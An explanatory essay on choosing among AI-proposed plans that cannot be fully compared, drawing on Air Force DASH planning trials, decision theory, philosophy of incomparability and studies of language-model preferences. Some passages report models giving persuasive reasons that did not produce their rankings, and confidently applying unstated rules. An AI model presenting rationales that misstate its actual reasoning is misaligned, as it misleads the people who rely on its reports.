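# Choosing among several AI-proposed plans that cannot be fully compared

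## Several machine-made plans and no full way to compare them

An AI model can answer one request with several plans, and a person or organization then has to choose one. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, has a standard rule that ranks every option from best to worst, provided the chooser can say how likely each outcome is and how good it would be. Often the chooser can't. They may not know how the plans would turn out, and they may have no usable account of why the model proposed those plans or ranked them as it did. Military planners already work in similar conditions, and a recent series of experiments gives some idea of what sets of AI-generated plans look like.

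### The Air Force planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of short trials in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams, most of them from private companies, built AI tools for the crews who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle. The second trial, DASH-2, was held in July and covered only the task of finding the best available weapon system for a given target. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, later told reporters that staff had produced three courses of action (the military term for candidate plans) in about 16 minutes, while AI tools had produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the AI tools produced 400 times as many plans per minute.

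Not all of the machine plans would have worked. Claude described the errors as subtle, and The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* includes his example of a tool that might match a target with an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloudy weather.

Other official accounts of DASH-2 are more favorable, and their numbers differ. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, written for the public affairs office of an Air Force wing, reported that the AI produced 30 times as many options as people did, with accuracy on par with theirs. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team that led the trials, put the gain in speed at sixteenfold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Claude's figures match neither result. Ten plans is a little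 over three times as many as three, and eight seconds is 120 times as fast as 16 minutes. Perhaps one official measured a single problem and the others a whole hour's work, but none of them explains the gap.

The accounts are easier to reconcile on quality. Claude said that some machine plans were unworkable, and Ohlund said that the software's error rate was comparable to people's. Both can be true if the staff's plans also failed fairly often. Henley reports that 70 percent of the recommendations from one company's algorithm were valid, and that a single change would have raised the share to more than 90 percent.

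DASH-3, held in the autumn of 2025, also measured how often people's plans were viable. The problems were broader than before, such as rerouting aircraft whose home base was damaged or protecting a drifting Navy vessel. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard. Six companies and one in-house team took part, so these figures compare the best tool with people's typical performance.

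Ohlund himself listed further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Most of the participants knew air operations, but the organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems that also involved sea, space and electronic warfare, to be solved in an hour under constant pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare capabilities. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the 97 percent tool first normalised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative passages so that its software could process them. Henley notes that the simulation did not fully include weather and that staff entered airfield closures and delays by hand, so DASH-3 is weak evidence on whether the tools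 still make mistakes like the cloud-cover one.

The trials support the fairly modest claim that a tool with well-prepared data can produce a menu of mostly workable plans much faster than a stressed crew working outside its specialty. DASH-3 did not test whether such a tool would beat experienced planners on familiar problems.

### A plan that works and the plan to pick

DASH-3 scored plans on viability. *The Machine Staff*, a 2026 War on the Rocks commentary, explains viability as roughly whether a plan could work given constraints such as fuel and the make-up of the force. Each plan passes or fails on its own, so the score can't be used to tell which of two passing plans is better.

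Marine Corps teaching separates the two questions. In Marine Corps University's *5-13 Pos Eval Criteria*, a page of training material, a plan must first be suitable, feasible, acceptable, distinguishable and complete. A plan that passes is then judged against a second set of criteria, which the commander chooses. In a companion page, Marine Corps University's *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, the commander's choices include tempo, risk, logistics, political considerations and the potential for friendly casualties. A plan can meet every criterion in the first set and still be a poor choice under the second.

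Screening narrows the choice less when more plans pass, so as machines get better at meeting the first set, more of the choice depends on the second. With three plans and a 48 percent pass rate, one or two pass on average, and the choice is nearly settled. With ten plans and a 97 percent pass rate, nine or ten pass. The plan counts come from DASH-2 and the pass rates from DASH-3, so this is an illustration, not a result of either trial.

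The Air Force seems to expect this. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in its scheme for developing an executable plan, and Ohlund wants the software to do more of the preparation. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he described an arrangement in which the computer makes and prioritises all the recommendations and the person "will then just make some final decisions". After a follow-up experiment in May 2026 that combined several tools, he told DefenseScoop that the aim was to give commanders the best possible "menu of decisions" (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, he said future trials will make people weigh trade-offs and decide "when there is no perfect answer". In July 2026, the U.S. Army tried out its own planning tool, COA-GPT, which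 also generates and compares options.

### Decision tables and expected utility

A small example makes it easier to see what a full comparison needs. Suppose a town council asks an AI model how to spend its winter budget and gets four plans back. Plan A puts everything into roads and riverside trade. Plan B puts everything into flood barriers and closes the riverfront. Plans C and D each split the money, and D does so with weaker equipment. The winter will be either mild or severe. A *decision table* has one row for each plan, one column for each way the world might turn out, and a payoff in each cell:

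| Plan | Mild winter | Severe winter |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 100 |
| C | 45 | 45 |
| D | 40 | 30 |

The payoffs are *utilities*, numbers that express how good the chooser judges each result to be. The ends of the scale are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, but the spacing has a meaning. A payoff of 45 for C means that the council would be equally content with C's result for certain or with a gamble that has a 45 percent chance of a result worth 100 and a 55 percent chance of a result worth 0. The council chose the numbers itself by looking at what each plan would have it do and estimating the consequences in each kind of winter. These payoffs are separate from any score that the model attaches to its own plans.

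A *probability* is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely a future is. Write *p* for the probability of a severe winter; a mild one then has probability 1 − *p*. The *expected utility* of a plan is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by the probability of the future in which it occurs:

expected utility = (1 − *p*) × payoff in a mild winter + *p* × payoff in a severe winter

If the council knows that *p* is 0.2, plan A has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0, which is 80. Plan C has 45 whatever the weather. Plan D has 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 30, or 38, and plan B has 20. Ranked from highest to lowest expected utility, the plans are A, C, D, B.

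This is a *complete ranking*, meaning that for any two plans, either one is better or the two are equally good. Whether expected utility can produce such a ranking depends on whether its inputs are available. With those inputs, it assigns each plan a single number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

### Three obstacles to comparison

Probabilities are the input most obviously likely to be missing. The council may know exactly what each plan would achieve in either kind of winter but have no good figure for *p*, perhaps because forecasters disagree or because the records contain too few severe winters. In a battle, the missing probabilities are often those of the opponent's next move. In these cases the table of outcomes is full, but the chooser does not know how much weight to give each column.

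People may know how likely each outcome is without having settled how much each one matters. Plan A favours the shops and plan B favours the houses by the river, and the councillors may disagree about how much lost trade is acceptable to keep one house dry. Even a single councillor may be unable to decide. A perfect weather forecast would not help, because they still need to judge what matters more. The Marine Corps commander who wants both tempo and low casualties has the same problem when one plan is quicker and another is safer, because the list of criteria includes both goals but not how much of one to give up for the other.

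The third obstacle is missing information about the plan itself, as with Claude's infrared weapon. An officer may have an exact forecast of cloud and firm views about what the strike should achieve, and will still misjudge the plan if nobody has told them how the weapon finds its target. This obstacle is easy to overlook because it may not cause any doubt. People usually know when they don't know *p*, but someone who has missed a hidden dependency will confidently write a number in the cell.

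Machine-made menus probably make this last problem worse. They appeal partly because they contain options the chooser would not have thought of, and those tend to be the hardest for the chooser to judge. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger, one of the battle managers in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a particular reconnaissance aircraft, although a space system might do the job without putting the aircraft in danger. He welcomed the wider choice but said he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems.

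The obstacles call for different remedies. Better forecasts narrow the range of probabilities, deliberation can settle values, and inspecting or testing a plan reveals what the chooser does not know about it. Where the remedy is unavailable or comes too late, two plans may stay *incomparable*, meaning that neither ranks above the other, nor do they rank as equal. Philosophers distinguish this from what Ruth Chang calls parity.

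### When the model's reasons are out of reach

The expected-utility formula does not include the model's *rationale*, the reasons that led it to propose a plan or rank it where it did. A chooser with a full table and a known *p* would not need the rationale, but it can help fill in an incomplete table. From the ranking alone, the council could not tell whether the model put plan B first because it had found a seasonal forecast the council had never seen or because it had misread the budget. The council would want to know in either case, and learning about the forecast would change its view of *p*.

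Sometimes the reasons exist but the chooser does not get them in time. A company may keep its scoring method secret, or the list of plans may be too long. Two of the companies in DASH-2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 per problem and 100 a minute. Nobody can read even a one-line justification for each at that pace. If the crew looks only at the tool's first few suggestions, it is relying on the tool's ranking to rule out the rest for reasons that nobody has checked.

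In other cases the chooser has plenty of time but cannot follow the reasoning. Ohlund said the DASH-3 tools considered risk, fuel, time constraints, the make-up of the force and geographical routing together. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* describes a 2026 follow-up experiment in which one tool recommended actions against a target, a second ranked the capabilities suited to each action, and a third built a plan around each ranked match in turn. In each simulation, different companies had built the three tools. A complete explanation of why one plan came out ahead of another would have to cover all three, and an officer might reasonably give up before reaching the end of it.

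The most awkward case is a reason that is short and clear but did not produce the ranking. A model can write a sensible paragraph in favour of its first choice even if nothing in the paragraph influenced that choice, and there is evidence that stated reasons do sometimes mislead in this way. In DASH-2, the tools often gave reasons for their rankings, and DefenseScoop reports that these gave battle managers more confidence in their decisions. That confidence is justified only to the extent that the reasons reflect how the tools ranked the plans, which the crews had little chance to examine. War on the Rocks raises a related worry that as machine output becomes more coherent, persuasive reasoning may conceal a weak assumption. More reading time would solve the problem of an overlong list of plans, but it helps much less when the stated reasons are not the ones behind the ranking.

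### The four plans when the probability is uncertain

Now suppose that the council has no usable rationale from the model and does not know *p* either. Its evidence rules out the extremes. A severe winter has a probability of at least 0.2 and at most 0.6, and the evidence goes no further than that. The payoffs stay as they were, so values and missing information cause no trouble here, and the uncertain probability is the only obstacle left. The expected utility of each plan now depends on where in the range *p* lies:

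| Plan | Expected utility | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 − 100*p* | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 100*p* | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| C | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| D | 40 − 10*p* | 38 | 35 | 34 |

Plan A is best by a wide margin when *p* is 0.2, but at 0.6 plan B is best and A is third. B overtakes A at 0.5, which is inside the range, so the council's uncertainty about *p* affects which plan is best. If the evidence had limited *p* to between 0.2 and 0.4, A would have been best throughout and the council could have chosen it.

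The council's evidence does not favour 0.4, the middle of the range, over 0.3 or 0.55. Setting *p* at 0.4 would put plan A ahead of plan B by 60 to 40 and restore a complete ranking, but that ranking would rest on a figure the council picked because it needed one. Expected utility gives a definite answer for each value of *p* but no single answer for the whole range. It does rank plan C above plan D at every value of *p*, because C does better than D in both kinds of winter.

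## What it means that two plans cannot be compared

The town council could not rank plans A and B because it had no good estimate of how likely a severe winter was. Even a chooser who knows exactly what two plans would achieve may be unable to rank them if the chooser's values are unsettled.

Suppose the council also has a damaged bridge, and the model offers two plans for repairing it. Engineers have scored both out of ten for safety and speed, and nobody disputes the scores:

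| Plan | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 3 |
| Q | 4 | 8 |

To combine the scores, the council needs a *weight* for safety, a number *w* between 0 and 1 that expresses how much safety counts. Speed then has the weight 1 − *w*.

overall score of P = 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 5*w*

overall score of Q = 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 4*w*

The councillors agree that any safety weight from 0.4 to 0.7 is reasonable but have no grounds for choosing one figure in that range over another. Q leads by 6.4 to 5 at a weight of 0.4, and P leads by 6.5 to 5.2 at 0.7. The scores are equal at 5/9, or about 0.56, and the order flips there. The order of plans A and B flipped in the same way, but it depended on an unsettled probability, whereas this one depends on a judgment about what matters.

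### Incomparable, equal or merely unknown

Two plans are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Decision theorists usually rule this out with an axiom called *completeness*, which requires a complete ranking of the options. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls incomparable options incommensurable, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that this word has many interpretations. Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, applies it only to things that have no common unit of measurement, which can still be easy to rank. For example, no unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, yet the achievement plainly adds more to a person's life.

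A chooser who looks at P and Q and can't say which is better could be in any of several positions:

| Position | How P and Q are related | If P improves slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | They are equally good | P becomes the better plan |
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but the chooser does not know which | The chooser may still be unable to tell |
| Vagueness | "Better overall" is too imprecise to give a definite answer | There may still be no definite answer |
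| Parity | They can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equal | They may still be on a par |
| No comparison possible | Nothing relates their overall value | There is still nothing to relate them |

Chang describes options on a par as very different in kind but in the same neighbourhood of value. They count as incomparable under the broad definition above, because neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. But Chang uses "incomparable" only for options that have no comparative relation at all.

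### The small-improvement argument

Indifference is the only position in which a slight improvement is sure to settle the choice. Philosophers use this fact to argue that some options really are neither better, worse nor equal. Let P+ be the same repair plan with a safety score of 8.5 in place of 8. The argument, in the form that Chang gives it, then runs as follows:

1. P is neither better nor worse than Q overall.
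2. P+ is better than P overall.
3. P+ is not better than Q overall.
4. So P and Q are not equally good. If they were, anything better than P would also be better than Q, and P+ would be better than Q.
5. So P is neither better than Q, nor worse, nor equally good.

The scores fit these premises. P+ scores 3 + 5.5*w*, which beats P at every weight in the council's range. Against Q, the improvement only lowers the weight at which the ranking reverses, from 0.56 to about 0.53. At a weight of 0.4, Q still leads by 6.4 to 5.2.

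A large enough improvement would settle the comparison. If the engineers raised P's speed from 3 to 5.5, P would win at every weight in the range, though only by 6.5 to 6.4 at the lower end. Raising its safety to a perfect 10 instead would not be enough.

In 1974 Ronald de Sousa published what Chang believes is the first version of the argument. Twenty years earlier, the statistician Leonard Savage had used related premises only to tell from people's behavior whether they preferred an option or were indifferent. Chang adds that the same standard of comparison must apply throughout, a condition some versions leave out. If the "improvement" to P were a cash gift to the councillors, P+ might be better for them without being a better way to repair a bridge. Premises 2 and 3 would then use different standards, and the conclusion would not follow.

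### Could it all be ignorance?

One objection to premises 1 and 3 is that there may be one correct safety weight that nobody knows. If it is 0.6, for example, P is better than Q by 6 to 5.6, and both premises are false. The councillors would still hesitate over P and Q, and they would also hesitate over P+ and Q, so their hesitation is equally good evidence for ignorance and for incomparability. Wang notes that only a minority of philosophers think all such difficulty comes from ignorance. Wang disagrees with them but does not try to refute them.

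Chang's reply starts from cases in which the chooser can hardly be ignorant. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and finds that neither tastes better. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but it still does not taste better than the sorbet. The taster has the final say on which dessert tastes better to them right now, so there seems to be no hidden fact for them to discover. Chang makes the same point about someone who must choose between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches.

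Chang argues that knowledge is too high a standard for choices where nobody has that kind of authority. People act on practical certainty all the time, such as when they feel sure enough that the kitchen light is off that they don't go back to check. How sure they need to be depends on the stakes, and they need to be much surer that no infant is in a parked car. Chang thinks a chooser can sometimes be practically certain that neither option is better and that the two are not equal.

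The dessert case is fairly convincing, but choosing a bridge repair is very different from choosing a dessert. A councillor has no special authority over whether a repair is safe, and perhaps none over how much other people's safety should count. Chang presents the step from small personal choices to weighty ones as an extrapolation. Her argument makes it plausible that incomparable options exist, but it does not show that any particular pair of AI-proposed plans is incomparable.

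Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, tests particular cases by asking whether the choice would still be difficult if the chooser had perfect knowledge of the facts and of what matters. With P and Q, everyone accepts the scores, so the facts are not in dispute. The disagreement is about what matters, since those who blame ignorance think that perfect knowledge of it would include an exact safety weight, and Chang does not. The test can still show whether more facts would help. If the council would be just as stuck with a perfect engineering report, it should not spend money on another one.

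### Could it be vagueness?

A second objection is that the phrase "better overall" is vague. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, and perhaps the meaning of "better" doesn't fix an exact weight for safety. On a common account of vagueness, a claim is definitely true only if it is true under every acceptable way of making the vague word precise. Each weight between 0.4 and 0.7 would be one such way, and every weight except 5/9 makes either P or Q the better plan. Premise 1 is then not true, because P is "neither better nor worse" than Q only at 5/9. It is merely unsettled whether P is better or worse. John Broome is the best-known defender of the view that incomparability is vagueness.

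Chang replies that vagueness in language cannot explain why a choice is hard, because people who agonise over a career or a bridge are not stuck on the meaning of a word. She also argues that if it is indeterminate what someone should do, whether the vagueness is in language or in the world itself, they can rationally settle the matter any way they like. That would make hard choices much less serious than they seem.

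This second reply is only as strong as the intuition behind it. Some people, including Wang, think it is sometimes fine to just pick one of two incomparable options, and they will not see why the vagueness view has to explain anything further.

### Several permissible orderings

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, model value comparisons using the set of permissible preference orderings. A plan is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher. Two plans are incomparable if it is permissible to prefer either one.

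In the bridge example, each weight from 0.4 to 0.7 produces one permissible ordering. Orderings with a weight below 5/9 rank Q above P, and those with a higher weight rank P above Q, so the two plans are incomparable. Every ordering ranks P+ above P, but some still rank Q above P+, which is the pattern the small-improvement argument relies on. Other plans are comparable on this account, as they should be. A third plan, R, that scores 1 for safety and 9 for speed would be the fastest of the three, but Q beats it at every weight in the range, so Q is better than R.

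Hájek and Rabinowicz compare the permissible orderings to the members of a jury. They suggest that a person torn between two options is like a jury whose members disagree somewhat. Such a person could reasonably give safety a little more weight or a little less.

They also allow for degrees. The larger the share of permissible orderings that put one option first, the closer that option is to being better, and if nearly all of them put it first, it is "almost better". If the council used these shares to break its deadlock, the result would depend on how it measured the weights. If it spreads the safety weights evenly from 0.4 to 0.7, P comes first in about 48 percent of the range. If it instead measures the same weights by how many times as much safety counts as speed, and spreads them evenly from about 0.67 to 2.33, P comes first in 65 percent of the range. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024),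 in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, call the idea of degrees a step forward, although they argue that it resolves a well-known puzzle about population size only with serious drawbacks.

The account leaves open which orderings are permissible. If the council decided that no weight above 0.55 was reasonable, Q would be the better plan outright. The dispute then shifts from which weight is right to which weights are reasonable, which may be easier to settle, though not always.

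### Parity, coin tosses and a hard limit on AI

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang distinguishes intrinsic grounds for picking at random, which come from how the options relate to each other, from extrinsic grounds, such as saving time. She argues that a coin toss is always intrinsically permissible when the chooser is uncertain, when the options cannot be compared at all, or when a vague concept leaves the answer open, but never when the options are on a par. In that case the chooser has to commit to one option, and in Chang's view this commitment can itself create a reason for choosing it.

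If its plans are on a par, a council with a month to choose could not toss a coin, though a crew with ten seconds still could, on extrinsic grounds. But the council would first need to know that the plans are on a par and that it is not merely ignorant of which one is better, and this is the hardest part of the dispute to settle. Wang also thinks the rule is too strict. If Lisbon has lower prices and Barcelona has better architecture, a traveller who finds the two incomparable can surely just pick one. How to act once plans are found to be incomparable depends on more than whether they are on a par.

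Goodman uses parity to argue that there are choices AI cannot and should not resolve. Developers train machine-learning systems with an *objective function*, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to one number. Given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so an objective function cannot represent parity.

Goodman's main example is a company that wants its hiring algorithm to treat men and women fairly. Researchers have proposed more than 21 definitions of algorithmic fairness, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues have shown that three attractive conditions generally cannot all hold at once. Goodman takes the rival definitions to be on a par and argues that only people, as moral agents, can commit to one of them. But a proof that several conditions conflict does not show that they are on a par, because one of them may still be the best in a particular case.

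Wang accepts that the question Chang and Goodman raise is important but thinks they apply the theory badly. Chang does not specify which kind of AI she means. Goodman considers only two branches of machine learning, and he wrote before ChatGPT was released. Neither considers that a language model asked about a hard choice will often reply that it is hard and give a decent account of the reasons for each side.

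Chang wants a machine to stop and wait for a person when it faces a hard choice, and Wang asks why this should be a requirement. People have relied for decades on ordinary software that cannot recognise hard choices, and a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would be useless and dangerous. Wang also thinks these systems do not respond to reasons at all, and so objects to applying a theory about responding to reasons to them.

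The point about language models is the strongest objection to Goodman's limit, because developers can train a system with a single-number objective and still get one that writes "these two plans are on a par". Wang doubts, however, that this sentence reflects any real comparison, because predicting what people would say about two options is different from weighing them.

### What a weighted score leaves out

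Wang's diagnosis, the *identification problem*, is narrower than Goodman's. It concerns AI systems that choose by optimising several objectives at once. Wang claims that neither of the two standard methods can detect incomparable options.

The first method combines the objectives into one weighted score, as the council did for its bridge. Planning software in self-driving cars does this by adding up terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use and taking the path with the best total. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and Wang observes that nobody claims the results are a defensible ethical judgment. With a safety weight of 0.5, this method would put Q ahead of P by 6 to 5.5. The council could not tell from that result that the order flips at a weight of 0.56.

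The second method lists every option that cannot be improved on one objective without a loss on another. This list is called the *Pareto front*. Wang's example is a study in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donor livers in the United States. They recorded outcomes including total deaths, regional differences in access, and transport distance. They then kept only the policies on the Pareto front and left the choice among them to policymakers.

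The Pareto front is a good filter, but two plans on it may be incomparable, equally good, or one better than the other. P and Q are both on the front. So is R, the very fast and unsafe plan, because no other plan is as fast, even though Q is better than R at every reasonable weight. If 0.5 were the only reasonable safety weight, a plan scoring 8 for safety and 4 for speed would be exactly as good as one scoring 4 for safety and 8 for speed, and the front would include both.

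A model's own uncertainty is not enough to show that two options are incomparable. Wang points out that a system could give them nearly the same probability of being the right choice because they are incomparable, because they are equally good, or because the system is short of information.

### An ensemble that has to agree

These failures come from committing to one set of weights or to none. Wang suggests using several sets together. The system would contain several scoring models, each with slightly different but precise weights, and would prefer one option to another only if every model scored it higher. If every model scored the two options as equal, the system would be indifferent. If the models disagreed, it would report a hard choice. Systems that combine several models, known as *ensembles*, usually take a vote, which would hide the disagreement that Wang wants to detect.

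For the bridge, three scoring models with safety weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 would be enough. The first two score Q above P, but the third scores P higher, so the system reports a hard choice. It also reports a hard choice between P+ and Q, so it passes the small-improvement test. All three models score Q above R.

Wang offers the ensemble as a conceptual proposal and has not built or tested it. Its answers would depend on who chose the weights. If it included only the models at 0.4 and 0.5, both would rank Q higher, and the system would not detect the hard choice. Trained scoring models also make mistakes, so a disagreement could come from an error in one of them rather than a difference in values.

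Engineers already have a similar method, *robust optimisation*, which checks how a choice performs over a range of possible weights. Wang distinguishes the two because robust optimisation assumes that a correct weight exists but is unknown, while the ensemble assumes that there isn't one. This affects what the council should do about a disagreement, but changes the calculation little. A council with a spreadsheet could get most of the benefit by recalculating the scores at both ends of its range of weights.

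Finding out which weights people consider reasonable is harder than running the calculation, partly because of how developers collect data on preferences. They commonly show people two answers from a language model, ask which is better and use the replies to train a scoring model. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, note that people usually cannot reply that the two are incomparable to them. Someone who must choose anyway may pick one answer today and the other next week. The paper proves that a system learning from these choices will infer that the person is less than fully rational. The system then treats the inconsistency as noise, even though the person had a sensible reason not to rank the answers.

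### Testing language models on undetermined comparisons

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested whether language models can identify comparisons that have no answer. Four models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the openly available OSS-120B) answered questions about randomly generated preferences. Some questions could be answered from the preferences, but for the others the only correct reply was that the answer could not be determined. The set contained 1,740 different questions, which became 3,360 prompts when the researchers varied the format.

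In the most revealing task, a model saw one person's ranking of single items and had to work out which of two bundles the person would prefer. Suppose someone ranks four items *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, from best to worst. The bundle of *a* and *c* beats the bundle of *b* and *d*, because *a* is better than *b* and *c* is better than *d*. But the ranking alone does not determine whether the person would prefer *a* and *d* or *b* and *c*, because the first bundle has both the best item and the worst.

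With complete rankings of 50 items, all four models got every comparison right when one bundle beat the other item by item. When the ranking left the bundles incomparable, three of the models never replied that the question was undecidable, and GPT-5.2 did so 17 percent of the time. The models applied a *lexicographic* rule, which compares the best item in each bundle and looks at the next-best only if there is a tie, in between 83 and 100 percent of their answers. Across three kinds of ranking, the figure never fell below 80 percent for any model. All four models always chose a single highly ranked item over a bundle of more than 20 lower-ranked ones.

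A lexicographic rule is one way to compare bundles, but an extreme one. For the council's bridge, a rule that put safety first would choose P over Q however slow P was. This amounts to giving safety a weight of 1, well outside the range the council considers reasonable.

The models' answers rarely included the assumption behind them. When the researchers rescored the bundle answers to give credit to any that openly stated the rule, no model's accuracy rose by more than 17 percentage points. Randomness in the models' output does not seem to be the cause either. With randomness set to zero, neither Claude Sonnet 4.5 nor OSS-120B declined to answer any of 60 such comparisons.

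The models detected some kinds of missing information more reliably than others. GPT-5.2 always detected when an item was missing from a list. But when asked to rank four items, two of which the person had never ranked, GPT-5.2, Claude and OSS-120B never limited their ranking to the two they could place. Gemini did so at most 20 percent of the time.

An obvious remedy is to let models answer "there is not enough information to decide". Hosseini and colleagues tested this by giving four models a list of pairwise preferences among 100 items and asking whether a chain of preferences linked two given items. In the hardest version, Claude never recognised an unlinked pair when it answered freely, but with the extra option all four models recognised nearly all of them. However, the option also led Claude to answer that there was too little information when a long chain did link the pair, and its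 accuracy on such pairs fell from 100 to 33 percent. Gemini's accuracy on them stayed at 100 percent. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B had done well on unlinked pairs even without the option, but partly because they stopped searching too early, which also made them miss real chains.

Letting the models write and run code did not help with the bundles. They built the lexicographic rule into their programs, and every answer to an undetermined question was wrong. Worked examples and instructions not to make assumptions did not reliably fix the problem. Models released since then may do better.

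These experiments measured whether models detect missing information, which falls under ignorance in the table above. The person whose ranking the model was given might have a firm but unstated preference between the two bundles. The study doesn't show whether a model can recognise parity, and Wang argues that behavior alone could never show this, because incomparability, equality and uncertainty can all lead to the same choices. The practical risk for the council is much the same whether its plans are on a par or information is missing. The council may tell a model that safety matters more than speed, without giving a weight, and get back a confident ranking based on a rule that nobody on the council chose.

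A different kind of test looks for inconsistency in a model's choices. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models choose repeatedly between pairs of items, in four tasks of 50 items each. In one task, based on dilemmas about a runaway car, the model picked which person to sacrifice. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but also picked the old woman over the athlete.

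Several rankings combined can produce such a circle, though no single ranking can. If one juror ranks three options X, Y, Z, a second ranks them Y, Z, X and a third Z, X, Y, then two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z and two prefer Z to X. Chawla and colleagues showed that, in nearly all of their data, random noise around one ranking could not account for the inconsistencies. A statistical model in which each answer comes from one of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. In the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was about 2.6 for human participants. The higher figures are uncertain, because in trials on artificial data the method became less reliable once there were five rankings to recover.

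The factual tasks count against treating these rankings as the jurors of Hájek and Rabinowicz. When the question was which of two American cities has more people, the estimate for OLMo 3 7B was also about 4.9 rankings. City populations have only one correct order, so most of those rankings must be wrong. A model can switch between rankings because several are reasonable or because it doesn't know the answer, and someone who asks it only once will not see that it switches.

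## Decision rules when probabilities are uncertain

For the winter budget, unlike the bridge, the council has settled its values and lacks only the probability of a severe winter. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for this situation. Utkin and Augustin (2005), in *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information*, sort them into two types. When a probability has a range, each plan's expected utility has a range too. Some rules allow plans with overlapping ranges to remain unranked, so they only rule plans out and can leave several to choose from. Others turn each range into a single number, then use those numbers to rank every plan and pick the best.

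### Credal sets

A *credal set* is the set of probability assignments that the chooser's evidence leaves open. The council's credal set contains every value of *p* from 0.2 to 0.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares such a set to a committee in which each member holds one exact probability. *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) describes a chooser who consults several real experts and admits every probability between their lowest and highest estimates. It also gives the example of a traveller who is at least 80 percent sure of eating in a restaurant tonight but, knowing nothing about the city, can't say how likely she is to eat in a Chinese one.

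The philosopher Isaac Levi, who uses the term "credal set", argued that declining to name one probability may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not justify one, rather than from confusion (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). Levi's *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999) contrasts this with the strict Bayesian view that an ideally rational person always has one exact probability, even if they have trouble finding out what it is. The disagreement resembles the one about whether the bridge has a single correct safety weight that nobody knows.

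Each plan's expected utility changes at a steady rate as *p* rises, so its lowest and highest values are at the ends of the range:

| Plan | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 80 |
| B | 20 | 60 |
| C | 45 | 45 |
| D | 34 | 38 |

### Rules that only discard plans

The simplest rule, *statewise dominance*, needs no probabilities:

discard X if some plan Y does at least as well in every future and better in at least one

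This filter removes plan D, which does worse than C in both kinds of winter, and keeps A, B and C. In *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, Troffaes (2007) compares most of the rules in this family and applies this filter before any other.

*Interval dominance* compares the ranges in the table:

discard X if, for some plan Y, the lowest expected utility of Y is above the highest expected utility of X

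Interval dominance again eliminates D, because D never rises above 38 and A never falls below 40. The other three plans stay because each can reach at least 45, the highest minimum of any plan. Troffaes names no inventor for this rule and refers readers to a discussion by Zaffalon, Wesnes and Petrini. Its main attraction is that it takes little computation. For *n* plans, it requires 2*n* calculations of a lowest or highest value, while the next rule, maximality, requires *n*² − *n*. For 300 plans, as in the longest DASH-2 menus, that is 600 calculations compared with 89,700, so it makes sense to run interval dominance first and then a stricter rule on the remaining plans.

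Interval dominance needs a stricter rule after it. Troffaes imagines two bets on a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28 and 70 percent. The first pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, and the second pays 4.1 on heads but loses 0.3 on tails. The first has the higher expected value at every probability in the range, yet interval dominance keeps both because their ranges of expected value overlap. It in effect compares one bet at a low probability of heads with the other at a high one.

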